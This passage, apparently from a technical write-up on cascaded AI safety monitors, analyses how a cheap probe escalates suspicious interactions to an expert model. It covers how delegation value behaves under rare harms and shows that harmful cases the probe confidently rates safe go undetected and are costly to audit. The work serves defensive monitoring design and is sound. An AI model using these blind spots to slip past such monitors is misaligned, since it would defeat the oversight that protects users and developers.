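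An expert that helps on a balanced test can even make predictions worse in real traffic. Suppose its average delegation value is +0.40 on harmful cases and −0.10 on harmless ones, because it is more suspicious than the probe. On a balanced test, the overall average is +0.15, which is about what the strong expert achieved in the tests by Pona and colleagues. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the average is about −0.10. A developer could still use this expert, because a missed harm may be far worse than a false alarm. But delegation value gives equal weight to equal changes in probability on harmful and harmless cases, so the developer would have to give harmful cases more weight when training the escalation rule.

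### Cases that never reach the expert

In many cascades, the first stage sends suspicious cases to the expert and treats the rest as harmless. Suppose the first stage is a probe that escalates 50,000 of a million interactions, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the expert recognizes 90% of the harmful cases it sees, the cascade catches 81. A perfect expert would raise this to 90. Catching the other 10 would require changing the probe or the escalation rule.

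These misses are hard to discover because the system treats them as harmless. The developer could look for them by sending the expert a random sample of the cases that the probe didn't escalate, but in this example only 10 of those 950,000 cases are harmful. To have a 95% chance of including even one, the sample would need about 246,000 cases, almost five times as many as the cascade escalates in normal use. The expert would also have to recognize the harmful case.

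Checking more of the cases just below the escalation threshold would find harmful cases that the probe narrowly missed, and would use less compute. It wouldn't find those the probe confidently rates as safe, such as the conversation about damaging a car, which the probe gave a 0.00025 probability of being harmful.
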